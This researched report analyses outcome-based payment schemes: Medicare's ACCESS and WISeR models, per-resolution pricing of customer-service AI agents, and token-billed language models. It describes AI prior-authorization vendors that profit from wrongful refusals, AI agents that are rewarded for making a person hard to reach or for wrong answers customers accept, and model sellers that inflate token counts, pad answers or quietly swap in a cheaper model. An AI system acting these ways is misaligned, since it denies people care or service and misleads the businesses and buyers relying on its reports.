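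Providers have more reason to choose patients who are already well. Medicare normally pays only the lower rate for a patient who meets every target at enrollment. In the two cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks, however, it pays the full first-year rate if another clinician referred the patient. A provider can therefore receive $360 for a referred patient whose blood pressure was already well controlled and stays the same. Medicare also pays the referring doctor about $30 for each review of an update from the provider, up to roughly $100 a year. CMS's *ACCESS Model Outcome-Aligned Payment (OAP) Billing Guidelines* require the referring clinician's identification number on the claim. CMS could use these numbers to find a provider that gets many healthy patients from a few doctors.

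CMS also plans to publish each provider's risk-adjusted results in a directory. In early 2026, JD Supra's *Application Window Opens Soon for CMS ACCESS Model* pointed out that CMS had not explained how it would adjust the results or whether the adjustment would affect payment. The payment formula CMS later published uses the unadjusted success rate, so a provider that accepts difficult patients may look good in the directory and still lose part of its payment.

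### Patients who drop out of the count

CMS excludes people from ACCESS if the care may be unsafe or unsuitable for them, including those with severe heart failure, advanced kidney disease or moderate to severe dementia. Providers may propose further exclusions, but they need CMS's approval and may not exclude a whole condition. This is stricter than the British QOF, in which practices could decide for themselves which patients to exclude.

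Providers have some discretion over one exclusion, which covers people aged 81 and over with any sign of frailty during the year. Patients who become ineligible partway through no longer count in the success rate, so a provider may gain by recording that an 81-year-old who is about to miss a target is frail. CMS has promised guidance on frailty, and a precise definition would make it harder to use the exclusion this way.

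CMS applies a much tighter rule to patients who stop responding or choose to leave, and counts them as failures. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients succeed and 250 stop responding or leave. If CMS excluded those 250, the success rate would be 53% and the provider would be paid the full rate. Because CMS counts them, the success rate is 40%. The provider therefore has a reason to keep in touch with people who find the app confusing or lose interest.

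Providers may be able to get around this rule when they first enroll patients. CMS ends a patient's enrollment if the provider doesn't submit a baseline within 60 days. A provider could treat those two months as a trial and submit baselines only for patients who answer its messages. The others would apparently never count toward the success rate, which covers only enrolled patients. CMS could check for this by comparing how many patients each provider signs up with how many baselines it submits.

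After 90 days, patients can leave or switch to another provider. A patient who leaves counts as a failure for the old provider, which rewards good service but would also reward making it awkward to leave. Switching can also cost Medicare more, because a new provider can usually collect the first-year rate again if the patient still misses a target, while the old one would have received half as much for a second year. In the first track, Medicare would pay $288 instead of $144.

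### Depression scores that patients report themselves

In the behavioral health track, success depends on two questionnaires that every patient answers, the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety. Patients who start with a score of 10 or more must improve by 5 points on the PHQ-9 and 4 points on the GAD-7, while those who start below 10 must stay below it.

No device or laboratory can check these answers, and the company that treats the patient also collects them. Regression to the mean is a particular risk because people tend to seek help when they feel worst. Providers also have more choice over the timing of questionnaires than of blood pressure readings. They can submit final scores starting about six months after enrollment, so a provider whose app repeats the questions every week or two could wait for a good week.

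To keep providers from skewing patients' answers, CMS bars them from changing the wording, order or layout of the questions, and from using an app that has an answer selected in advance. CMS will ask for screenshots of what patients see. Providers receive only the lower rate for patients who score below 10 on both questionnaires, and those patients must have a referral and a recent history of depression. This limits the gain from enrolling people who are already well.

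At the end of treatment, patients also answer one question about whether they feel better or worse than when it began. The answer doesn't affect payment, but CMS will use it to check whether a change of 5 points is meaningful to patients. It could also help auditors, because if a provider's patients improve by 6 points on average but most of them report no change, something is probably wrong with the scores.

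### Patients far from a target, or already past it

ACCESS sets thresholds for each patient and for the provider, and both create cases in which better care earns nothing extra. A patient whose blood pressure starts at 160 counts as a success at 145 but not at 146. Reaching 120 earns the provider no more that year, even though CMS describes the drop to 145 as a minimum and wants patients below 130.

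The second year partly corrects this. A patient who finished at 145 must improve by another 15, for half the money, while a patient who finished below 130 only has to stay there. This gives the provider a reason to reach full control in the first year if it expects to keep the patient. The musculoskeletal track has no second year, so providers don't have this incentive there.

People with several conditions are worse off, because someone who gets their blood pressure under control but cannot lose 5% of their weight counts the same as someone who made no progress. Once the provider decides the weight target is out of reach, it has no financial reason to keep working on the blood pressure.

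A provider may overtreat a patient who is just short of a target. It could add another drug in the last few months at no cost to itself, because a pharmacy bills for the drug separately. An older person whose blood pressure drops too far may become dizzy and fall. CMS says it will monitor providers for excessive treatment and can remove those that persist.

A temporary improvement may also count as success. CMS first required providers to submit final results at the end of the 12 months, to make sure improvements lasted. It now lets them report early, and the result still counts if the patient gets worse afterward. To bill for the remaining months, the provider must continue to deliver care and submit measurements.

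A provider's own threshold matters most when its success rate is between 25% and 50%. A provider that expects 600 successes among 1,000 patients could have 100 fewer successes without losing any money, while one that expects 150 would need more than 100 additional successes before its payment rose. CMS can expel providers with very poor results, and the public directory gives the best ones a reason to keep improving, but both incentives are less direct than payment.

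A bonus for every success would close both gaps. In the example, Medicare could pay $144,000 plus $288 per success, which costs the same as the present formula at 500 successes. The provider would receive $216,000 at 250 successes and $374,400 at 800. However, Medicare's bill would be less predictable, and it would pay more to providers that reached 800 by choosing easy patients or favorable readings. The present cap on payment limits what providers can gain in these ways.

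### Reception and participation

According to Medical Economics (2026), CMS had accepted more than 150 organizations by April 13, 2026, and extended the deadline for the first group to May 15. By September the number was 160. Payerchin reports that they include specialty practices that work mainly online, wearable device makers and app developers, all of which had to enroll as Medicare providers.

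Some technology companies have another reason to take part. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* describes a pilot that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is running alongside ACCESS. A company may offer ACCESS patients certain digital devices that would normally need FDA authorization first, if it agrees with the FDA on a plan to limit risks and collect data. Patients must give special consent. The pilot lets companies test products on patients sooner, but some patients will use software whose safety and effectiveness the FDA has not yet fully reviewed.

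Providers' objections mostly concern money and preparation. McDermott+ found that the payment rates and reporting requirements had led both providers and digital health companies to question whether the work was feasible. Barr (2026), in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, argues that CMS is adding financial risk through ACCESS and other new programs faster than many doctors and health systems can build the technology to manage it. Barr, a physician, thinks this mismatch is a significant reason earlier programs of this kind had mixed results. If Barr is right, ACCESS will favor companies that already have the software, and ordinary practices will take part mainly by referring patients.

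CMS has promoted ACCESS to doctors and the public. Sutton explained the program on an American Medical Association podcast in the spring. In November, Medicare patients began receiving letters about it. In *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026), NCPA, an association of community pharmacists, told its members to expect questions.

In September, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, announced that private insurers covering 165 million Americans had pledged to adopt similar payment methods. CMS is giving them billing codes, a sample contract and the program code for calculating the deductions. Far fewer than 165 million people may ever receive care under such a contract. But if many insurers copy the formula, they will also copy its thresholds, and a provider that learns to exploit those thresholds in Medicare could do the same with private insurers.

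As of early December 2026, no outcome data exist. Providers that began in July can submit final scores for depression and pain from early January 2027 and final blood pressure readings from early April. The first patients finish their year in July 2027, and CMS cannot settle the withheld payments until after that. Meanwhile, CMS has decided to expand the program. *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that tracks for heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, substance use disorders and quitting tobacco will open in spring 2027, and that CMS will extend the payment period for chronic pain.

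## Medicare's WISeR model: paying AI vendors a share of prevented spending

While ACCESS pays companies when patients' health improves, another CMS program, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, pays them when Medicare avoids paying for a treatment. WISeR began on January 1, 2026 and runs until the end of 2031.

WISeR extends prior authorization, which traditional Medicare rarely requires, to 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, the services include steroid injections near the spine, electrical nerve stimulators and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS chose services it considers prone to fraud and waste or of little value to patients.

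In each state, one technology company uses AI to review the requests. The six companies are Zyter in Arizona, Genzeon in New Jersey, Innovaccer in Ohio, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Cohere Health in Texas and Virtix Health in Washington.

Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor sends a request, and the vendor should decide within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to speak to one of the vendor's clinicians. A doctor can also treat the patient without asking, but then the vendor reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

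### What a refusal earns

The contractors that normally process Medicare claims receive the cost of their reviews, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). WISeR vendors cover their own costs and earn money only from refusals:

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare typically pays in that area for the service and most other items billed with it on the same day. The discount is the share of claims for the service that Medicare was already denying as medically unnecessary in 2025, so vendors aren't paid for savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the vendor's quality score.

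If the benchmark is $4,000, the discount is 5% and the vendor has a high quality score, the vendor earns $950 for each refusal that stands.

| Vendor's decision | What happens next | Vendor's payment |
|---|---|---:|
| Approves the request | Medicare pays for the treatment | $0 |
| Refuses correctly | The refusal stands | $950 |
| Refuses wrongly | Nobody challenges the refusal | $950 |
| Refuses wrongly | The doctor wins an appeal, or gets approval by resubmitting within 120 days | $0 |

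CMS takes back the vendor's payment for any refusal that a doctor later overturns on appeal. But the vendor would have earned nothing by approving the request, so a reversal leaves it worse off only by the cost of the extra work. If that work costs $100, refusing a doubtful request is profitable on average unless doctors overturn more than about 90% of such refusals.

The formula can also pay vendors for savings that Medicare never makes. The guide treats a request as new if a different doctor submits it, or if the same doctor waits more than 120 days. In either case, the vendor apparently keeps its payment for the first refusal even if the patient then gets the treatment. The benchmark also doesn't deduct the cost of any other treatment the patient receives instead. But the vendor earns nothing from the money Medicare saves when doctors stop requesting unsuitable treatments because they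 expect a refusal.

### What the safeguards miss

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that several safeguards discourage wrongful refusals. A licensed clinician must review each refusal, so software cannot refuse care by itself. However, the clinician works for a company that profits from refusals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also cites research showing that AI recommendations often influence the people who check them. The nH Predict lawsuit raises the same concern.

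Appeals can correct a wrongful refusal only if someone is willing to pursue one. A doctor cannot directly appeal the refusal of a request, and must first treat the patient, bill Medicare and have the claim denied. Many doctors and patients won't risk thousands of dollars on the outcome of an appeal. Resubmitting the request is safer, but it takes staff time and makes the patient wait.

A vendor can refuse a request because of technical errors or insufficient documents, which may have little to do with whether the patient needs treatment. If the doctor then gives up, the vendor can still collect its payment, provided the request includes the few details CMS needs to calculate it. CMS says vendors have a reason to decide correctly the first time because they receive only one payment per patient for a service and bear the cost of every resubmission. That discourages repeated refusals of the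 same request, but a vendor still gains if the doctor gives up after the first one.

CMS audits are the most important safeguard because they can find wrongful refusals that nobody challenged. Audit results and the vendor's speed both count toward its quality score. This safeguard is limited because even the worst score reduces the vendor's payment by only 10%.

Two hypothetical vendors receive the same requests. Vendor A refuses 70, all correctly, and earns $66,500 with a high quality score. Vendor B refuses the same 70 and another 30 that it should have approved. If none of the refusals is overturned, Vendor B earns $85,500 even with the lowest score. CMS could remove the gain by cutting payment by the share of audited refusals that were wrong. A 30% cut would leave Vendor B with $66,500, the same as Vendor A, and a larger cut would make wrongful refusals unprofitable.

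Deadlines are meant to stop vendors from shifting costs to patients by delaying, but lateness affects pay through the same small adjustment. For serious failures, CMS can demand a corrective plan, withhold payments or remove a vendor. Removal would leave a state without a reviewer until CMS found another, although 60 other companies applied, according to records EFF obtained.

As a further safeguard, from July 2026 vendors exempt doctors from review if they have made at least 10 requests and had at least 90% of them approved. Vendors may set a lower threshold, and Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* page lists its threshold as 80%. In the example, Virtix would have earned $19,000 from a doctor who made 100 requests and had 80 approved, so the lower threshold goes against its financial interest in refusing requests. It also reduces the number of requests that Virtix has to review on time.

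### The precedent of the recovery auditors

Medicare has paid reviewers a share of savings before. Since about 2010, companies called recovery auditors have searched claims nationwide for payments that Medicare should not have made. They originally kept 9% to 12.5% of the money they recovered, and had to return their fee if a provider won an appeal. Unlike WISeR vendors, they also earned a fee for finding underpayments.

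Hospitals complained that auditors rejected short stays by claiming that the patient should have been an outpatient. The health department's Inspector General found in *Medicare Recovery Audit Contractors and CMS's Actions to Address Improper Payments* (2013) that providers appealed only 6% of the overpayments that auditors identified in 2010 and 2011, but won about 44% of those appeals. Appeals later became so numerous that hospitals waited years for a hearing. In 2014, Medicare offered to settle hospitals' pending appeals over short stays by paying 68% of the disputed amounts.

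The appeal results suggest that auditors made many mistakes in contested cases, but provide little evidence about the other 94%. Shi (2024), in *Monitoring for Waste*, studied the audits' effects on hospitals and patients more directly by comparing hospitals on either side of the borders between auditors' regions, where some faced much more aggressive auditing than others. Every dollar Medicare spent on the audits saved it between $24 and $29. Most of the savings came from care that hospitals stopped providing, not from money the auditors recovered.

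Shi also compared patients who reached the emergency department shortly before and after midnight, because a later rule made an audit more likely for those who arrived after midnight. Shi found no evidence that reducing admissions harmed borderline patients. Hospitals had higher administrative costs, mostly at the beginning, including spending on technology to judge whether an admission was necessary.

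This is the best evidence in favor of WISeR's approach, since it shows that reviewers paid by results can reduce waste without detectable harm. But the recovery auditors examined care that patients had already received, so a mistake cost the hospital money and gave it a strong reason to appeal. A WISeR vendor's mistake may leave the patient without treatment, and neither the doctor nor the patient can appeal until someone has taken the risk of paying for it. Shi's results for borderline hospital admissions also may not apply to people who need a procedure for severe pain.

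### Refusals and delays in the first year

In Texas, Cohere Health approves about 62% of requests on first submission, and a physician's review raises the total to 84%, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. About 22 of every 38 requests not approved at first were approved later, which suggests that either the initial screening or the doctors' paperwork was often inadequate. Private Medicare plans approved more than 92% of requests in full or in part in 2024.

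That leaves refusals in Texas at about twice the private plans' rate. But CMS selected the services WISeR covers because it suspected waste, so a higher rate does not prove that vendors refuse too much. Abe Sutton of CMS told Washington Post Intelligence that the agency expected some difference from private plans, particularly at the start.

The refusal rate in Washington, where Virtix is the vendor, is harder to explain. EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records about WISeR and published about 1,000 pages of them in September. They show that two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix refused more than it approved. CMS wrote to Virtix in March about "denial patterns that raise questions" and about blank or incomplete decision letters.

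Delays were widespread. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited, and one reported waiting more than six weeks for the tracking number that Medicare assigns to each request. In October, EFF released over 800 more pages, which Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*, introduce. Hanson describes the letters among them, in which CMS confronted four of the six vendors between January and March:

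- Genzeon had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days.
- Zyter had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients.
- Virtix had drawn several complaints from doctors and hospitals.
- Innovaccer had missed an extended deadline to open its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold payments.

Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of the backlog. Zyter blamed a compressed schedule and said the technical problems had not affected its clinical reviews. By September, CMS had also ordered Virtix to produce a corrective plan. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) notes that the order concerned lateness, not the accuracy of the company's AI.

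The payment formula probably did not cause most of these delays. CMS launched the program six months after announcing it, and about a month before the launch Innovaccer warned that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. The company planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, which would have earned it nothing. But the formula also did little to prevent the delays, because vendors lost so little money by being late.

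Much of the burden fell on patients and hospitals. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to receive in about two weeks, and hospitals had added staff to handle the paperwork. The state hospital association conducted the survey, and Senator Cantwell's office published it in its *Snapshot Report*. Both have an interest in the result, but CMS's letters and status reports support the general finding that delays were long.

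None of this shows how many refusals were wrong. In June, House Democrats complained in a letter published by Representative DelBene's office (2026) that CMS had not released comprehensive data on the program. When Think Global Health asked two vendors, Humata and Cohere, about refusal rates, they referred the questions to CMS. As with private plans, an audit of unchallenged refusals would be the best way to find out how many were wrong.

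### The dispute over WISeR's future

CMS defends WISeR mainly by saying that it doesn't change what Medicare covers. Vendors must apply the existing rules, and doctors supply the same information as before, only earlier. CMS also cites an estimate that waste accounts for about 25% of American health spending. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (AcademyHealth and Yaver, 2026) acknowledges that fee-for-service can encourage unnecessary treatment, but argues that WISeR creates barriers and delays for the patients who most need care. Doctors and patients interviewed for *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) called the trial "horrendous."

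In May 2026, GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice creating WISeR to Congress before the program took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO replied that it imposed new requirements on doctors and could affect which claims Medicare pays. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution by Senator Ron Wyden to repeal the program.

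Some Republicans also opposed WISeR. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or any similar program in traditional Medicare. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left WISeR running. That law expires on December 11, 2026, so opponents may try to add the ban to the next spending law. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3.

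CMS has said it may add more vendors, regions and services. An internal planning document from June 2025, which EFF obtained, lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions in later years. According to the document, some of these services would need more urgent decisions, so delays like those in early 2026 could do much more harm.

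## Customer service AI paid for each resolved query

Some customer service vendors charge a business when its customer stops asking for help, so they can profit when the customer gives up, as a WISeR vendor can when a doctor gives up after a refusal. These vendors sell *AI agents*, programs that answer customers' questions and can take actions such as changing a booking. Under per-resolution pricing, the business pays only when the agent settles a query without help from a human employee, but the customer is the one harmed by a bad answer.

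Paying per resolved query appeals to businesses because the vendor loses what it spent on computing when its agent fails. Futurum Group's *Salesforce's Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?* cites a survey of 830 software decision makers in the first half of 2026, in which 18.7% of enterprises used outcome-based pricing. OpenAI has begun offering similar terms to some major customers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*.

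### What vendors count as a resolution

Fin, a company formerly called Intercom, sells an AI agent of the same name. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, the company charges $0.99 when a customer confirms that an answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Fin calls the second case an "assumed resolution," even if the customer left out of frustration. The company does not charge if the agent detects the frustration and transfers the customer to a person, or if the agent's last message was a question that the customer never answered. When the agent runs on another company's help desk software, Fin assumes a resolution after 24 hours of silence.

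Zendesk waits 72 hours, then uses a language model to assess from the conversation whether the agent dealt with the request satisfactorily. If it did, the conversation counts as a "verified resolution" and the business pays for it. Otherwise it is a "contained resolution" and is free. *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service* (Tutova, 2026) reports that each verified resolution costs $1.50 for businesses that buy resolutions in advance and $2 for the rest.

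Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists a price of $2 per resolution for its Help Agent. *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* gives the exact rules for what counts as a resolution, which a Salesforce executive gave to Martin. The conversation must have at least two turns, the customer's final feedback must not be explicitly negative, and the customer must either finish without going to a person or give explicitly positive feedback. If the customer stops responding, Salesforce counts the query as resolved after two hours for messages or ten minutes for voice. Salesforce advertises that there is no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy," but under these rules that is true only if the customer says they are unhappy.

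Sierra, another vendor, agrees with each business on which outcomes the business will pay for. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* gives a resolved conversation, an upsell and a prevented cancellation as examples, and says that in most cases Sierra doesn't charge for a conversation that is transferred to a person.

| Vendor | Price | Does silence count as success? |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | Yes, after an answer |
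| Zendesk | $1.50 or $2 | Only if a language model approves the conversation |
| Salesforce | $2 | Yes, after at least two turns of messages |
| Sierra | Set by contract | Depends on the contract |

These definitions keep changing. Under Zendesk's rules from August 2024, some automatic replies counted as resolutions if nobody answered them within 72 hours. Zendesk stopped charging for those replies in May 2026. Fin broadened its definition in late 2025, according to *What is Outcome-Based Pricing?*, a blog post by My AskAI, a competing vendor. It renamed its paid unit from a "resolution" to an "outcome" and began charging when the agent completes a procedure that the business designed to end with a handoff to a person.

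Intercom defended the change by pointing out that some businesses need to involve a person to comply with regulations. That is reasonable, since an agent that collects the documents for an insurance claim has done useful work even if an employee must approve the claim. But a paid outcome no longer means the customer's problem is solved.

### The bill for 10,000 conversations

An invented example shows how much the definition of "resolved" matters. A business has 10,000 conversations in a month, and the agent solves the customer's problem in 5,500 of them. In the last column, a language model approves every confirmed conversation, 90% of those where the customer was satisfied but silent, and 20% of those where the customer gave up.

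| What happened | Conversations | Billed if silence counts | Billed after a check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Customer confirmed that the answer helped | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Customer was satisfied but said nothing | 3,500 | 3,500 | 3,150 |
| Customer gave up and said nothing | 1,500 | 1,500 | 300 |
| Customer went to a person | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 7,000 | 5,450 |
| **Bill at $0.99 each** | | $6,930 | $5,396 |
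| **Cost per solved problem** | | $1.26 | $0.98 |

If a customer's silence counts as a resolution, the business pays $1,485 for customers who gave up, and the actual price of a solved problem is 27% higher than the advertised one. The check removes most of that waste. But at Zendesk's advance price of $1.50, the checked conversations would cost $8,175, or $1.49 per solved problem, so a business that looked only at its bill would choose to count silence as a resolution.

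The stricter billing rule gives the vendor a stronger reason to improve its answers. Suppose an improvement would satisfy a customer who would otherwise give up without replying. A vendor that charges when customers stop replying earns $0.99 either way. With the check and a price of $1.50, the improvement raises the vendor's expected payment from $0.30 to $1.35.

The vendor's reported success rate also depends on which resolutions it counts. Until May 2026, Zendesk divided verified resolutions by all conversations, which would give 54.5% in this example. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that the rate now includes contained resolutions, which would raise it to 70% without any change in the service. Zendesk told businesses to expect an increase, recalculated up to two years of past results with the new formula, and still charges only for verified resolutions.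 But a manager who sees only the new rate may think that the agent solves 1,500 more problems than it does.

### Why silence is a poor measure

A customer who stops replying may have solved the problem, phoned the business or gone to a competitor. The Salesforce executive acknowledged that when a customer closes the browser tab, the company has "no visibility into why or what they do next." Zendesk criticizes other vendors for charging for conversations that simply end.

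Even a confirmed resolution can rest on a wrong answer. If an agent mistakenly tells a customer that a purchase is not refundable, the customer may believe it and type "Ok thanks," which Fin counts as a confirmed resolution. A language model that reads the conversation may also approve it, because nothing in the text shows that the answer was false. A vendor that bills when customers stop replying can profit from a bad answer without trying to, whereas British family doctors had to do something to game their blood pressure scores, even if it was only taking another reading.

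Zendesk also runs the language model check that determines what it can bill. If Zendesk made the model slightly more lenient, its revenue would rise, and businesses would have to read many conversations to notice.

Fin cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. This catches some false resolutions, but the rule doesn't explicitly cover customers who phone or start a new conversation. A customer who asks the same question in three separate conversations and gives up each time could apparently cost the business $2.97.

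### Making a person hard to reach

A vendor usually earns nothing when a customer goes to a person. It can reduce these transfers by giving better answers, but also by hiding the button for reaching a person or having the AI agent ask more questions first. In the example, suppose these obstacles make 300 of the 3,000 customers who would have gone to a person give up instead. This shifts the burden to those customers. If silence counts as a resolution, it also games the metric, because the vendor earns another $297 and its resolution rate rises from 70% to 73%, although it has solved no more problems.

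Under Fin's terms, the company does not charge if a customer explicitly asks for a person. But a business can set the agent to collect information before transferring that customer. Sher notes that if the customer then stops responding, the company counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it.

The business may not object, because it saves money too. If paying an employee to handle a query costs $6 (an invented figure), the business saves $1,800 in the short run from the 300 customers who gave up, about six times what the vendor gains. Most businesses would worry about losing those customers, but a water company whose customers cannot leave has less reason to.

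Vendors face a stronger temptation when they are paid for each cancellation they prevent. Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing* (2026) lists retaining a subscriber among the results a vendor can charge for. A subscriber who gives up trying to cancel looks the same on the bill as one who accepts a good offer. Others would have stayed anyway, so the business may pay for retention the agent did not cause. Sierra concedes that paying for outcomes works only where the software acts largely on its own and clearly causes the result, and that otherwise the business and the vendor get into "an endless debate."

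Under Zendesk Unlimited, a plan in early access, a business pays from $0.99 for each issue resolved "by AI, a human, or both," according to Tutova. Zendesk earns the same fee whoever solves the problem, so the plan doesn't reward it for keeping customers away from people. But Zendesk also has less reason to improve the AI, and when an employee solves the problem, the business pays both the employee and Zendesk.

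### Rights to reach a person

In a survey that Zendesk published in 2026, 84% of consumers said human help should always be available. Some customers in Europe now have a legal right to it.

Spain's customer service law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (2025), allows companies to use AI but requires them to provide a person on request. It covers large companies and providers of basic services such as water, energy and transport, although existing rules for finance and telecommunications take precedence, according to the legal publisher Tirant (2025). CAEB, a Spanish business association, says customers can ask for a person at any point, and companies must answer 95% of these requests in under three minutes on average. Companies must comply by December 28, 2026, according to Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*.

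A narrower European Union rule covers financial services sold online or by phone. It has applied since June 19, 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2023/2673*, 2023). If the seller uses a chatbot, a consumer can ask for a person before signing the contract. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran (2026) describes Ireland's new version as a right to speak to a person instead of an AI chatbot when buying financial products.

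These rights limit what a vendor or a business can gain by making a human agent hard to reach, and the Spanish time limit stops companies from using long waits to the same end. The rights are particularly useful for customers of utilities, who cannot easily switch providers when service is bad. But they do not help a customer who believes a wrong answer and so never asks for a person.

### Easy queries and falling costs

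A flat fee is the same for easy and hard queries. Suppose an easy query costs the vendor 10 cents and a hard one costs $1.50. At $0.99 per resolution, the vendor earns 89 cents on the easy query and loses 51 cents on the hard one, so it would rather transfer hard queries to the business's own staff. The business then overpays for easy answers, which some customers could have found on a help page, and still has to employ people for most of the difficult work.

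Salesforce made a similar argument in 2025 against charging $2 for every conversation. It compared its new prices to paying a lawyer $300 an hour but a neighbor's teenager $30 an hour to mow the lawn. A year later it introduced the Help Agent, which again costs $2 whether the query is easy or hard. The flat fee makes the bill easier to predict, which some businesses value more than a price that exactly matches the work.

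The fee also does not have to follow the vendor's costs. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that Intercom set Fin's price at $0.99 per resolution when it expected each one to cost $1.21, so it lost 22 cents each time. Fin's chief executive says Fin later reached profit margins typical of software. The price is still $0.99, so the vendor has kept the savings, as captioning companies did. But a business, unlike the relay fund, can ask another vendor for a lower price.

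Sierra defends setting prices independently of costs, arguing that a processed insurance claim is worth the same to the business whatever the AI model costs. The value does stay the same, but in a competitive market the price should still fall as rival vendors' costs fall.

### Paying per conversation or per action

Salesforce also sells customer service AI for $2 per conversation or $0.10 per action, such as looking up an order or updating a record. Neither price depends on success. Salesforce (2025) introduced the per-action price in May 2025. The table applies all three prices to the same simple query.

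| What happens | Per conversation | Per resolution | Per action |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The agent answers with two actions | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.20 |
| The agent needs six actions to answer | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.60 |
| The customer gives up silently after two actions, then gets the answer in a new conversation with two more | $4.00 | $4.00 | $0.40 |
| The agent takes two actions, then the customer asks for a person | $2.00 | $0.00 | $0.20 |

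Paying per action is cheapest in three of the four cases, and it suits simple queries. But it pays the vendor more when its agent takes unnecessary steps, much as pricing by token pays more for longer answers. In one of Salesforce's own examples, an appointment takes five actions and costs 50 cents because the agent looks up the available times twice. Salesforce earns the extra 10 cents whether the customer asked for other times or the agent first offered unsuitable ones.

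Paying per conversation rewards the vendor for repeat contacts, since a customer who has to come back brings in another $2. Per-resolution pricing is supposed to prevent this, but the third row shows that it doesn't if a customer's silence counts as a resolution. Per-resolution pricing has a clear advantage in the last row, where the vendor earns nothing because the customer needed a person.

### What a business can check

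Businesses that buy customer service AI can monitor it more easily than the FCC can monitor captions. Fin lets them find every conversation it charged for. In May, Zendesk (2026) added a table of the tickets behind each charge, and Salesforce says it will supply full transcripts if a business disputes a bill. Businesses can also check their own records of orders, refunds and phone calls to see whether a promised refund went through or whether a customer whose query was "resolved" phoned the next day.

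These records can change how cheap the AI seems. In the example, if 600 of the 1,500 customers who gave up call the business later, and each call costs $6, the business spends $3,600 on calls on top of its $6,930 AI bill.

Customers who never come back leave no such trace, so the business would also have to survey a random sample of these silent customers. In the example, about 30% of them would say the agent had not solved their problem. A contract could then require payment for only 70% of silent conversations, reducing the bill to $5,445, or $0.99 per solved problem. The vendor would also earn more by satisfying more of these customers. The main difficulty is that customers who gave up may be less willing than satisfied ones to respond, or more willing if they are angry.

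The success rates that vendors advertise are a poor substitute for such checks. Salesforce says its agent resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site, and Zendesk's chief executive told Tutova that AI resolves 80% to 90% of interactions at its most advanced customers. Both figures come from the sellers. They also use different definitions, so they cannot show which agent is better, and a resolution rate does not measure how many customers had to ask again.

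A business that finds poor results can move to another vendor, and Sierra says it loses customers and profit when it fails to deliver. But the business then has to rebuild its procedures and connect the new agent to its own systems, and discounts for buying in advance make it more expensive to leave early. Salesforce agreed in June to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026), and *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that it completed the purchase by September. This narrowed the choice of vendors, since a business that leaves Salesforce's $2 agent for Fin's $0.99 one is still a Salesforce customer.

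## Language models sold by the token and by subscription

A customer service vendor can charge for a finished conversation, but companies selling direct access to a language model usually charge a fixed price per token, which is a word or part of a word. This is an unusually opaque form of fee-for-service, because the seller counts the tokens and the buyer cannot see which model produced them. With many reasoning models, the buyer also pays for a long chain of hidden reasoning and sees at most a summary of it. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Token Inflation* that an audit relying on the seller's own evidence therefore cannot establish whether the bill is correct. Many individual users instead pay a flat monthly fee, which works like capitation.

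### Three ways to earn more from one answer

Charging per token gives the seller an incentive to report more tokens than the model wrote, to have the model write more than the question needs, and to use a cheaper model than the one advertised.

Suppose a seller charges 1 cent per 1,000 tokens. The advertised model costs 0.4 cents per 1,000 tokens to run and a weaker one costs 0.1 cents. A good answer takes 1,000 tokens.

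| What the seller does | Tokens written | Tokens billed | Price | Cost | Profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Serves and counts honestly | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0¢ | 0.4¢ | 0.6¢ |
| Reports 10% too many tokens | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1.1¢ | 0.4¢ | 0.7¢ |
| Makes the answer twice as long | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2.0¢ | 0.8¢ | 1.2¢ |
| Uses the weaker model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0¢ | 0.1¢ | 0.9¢ |

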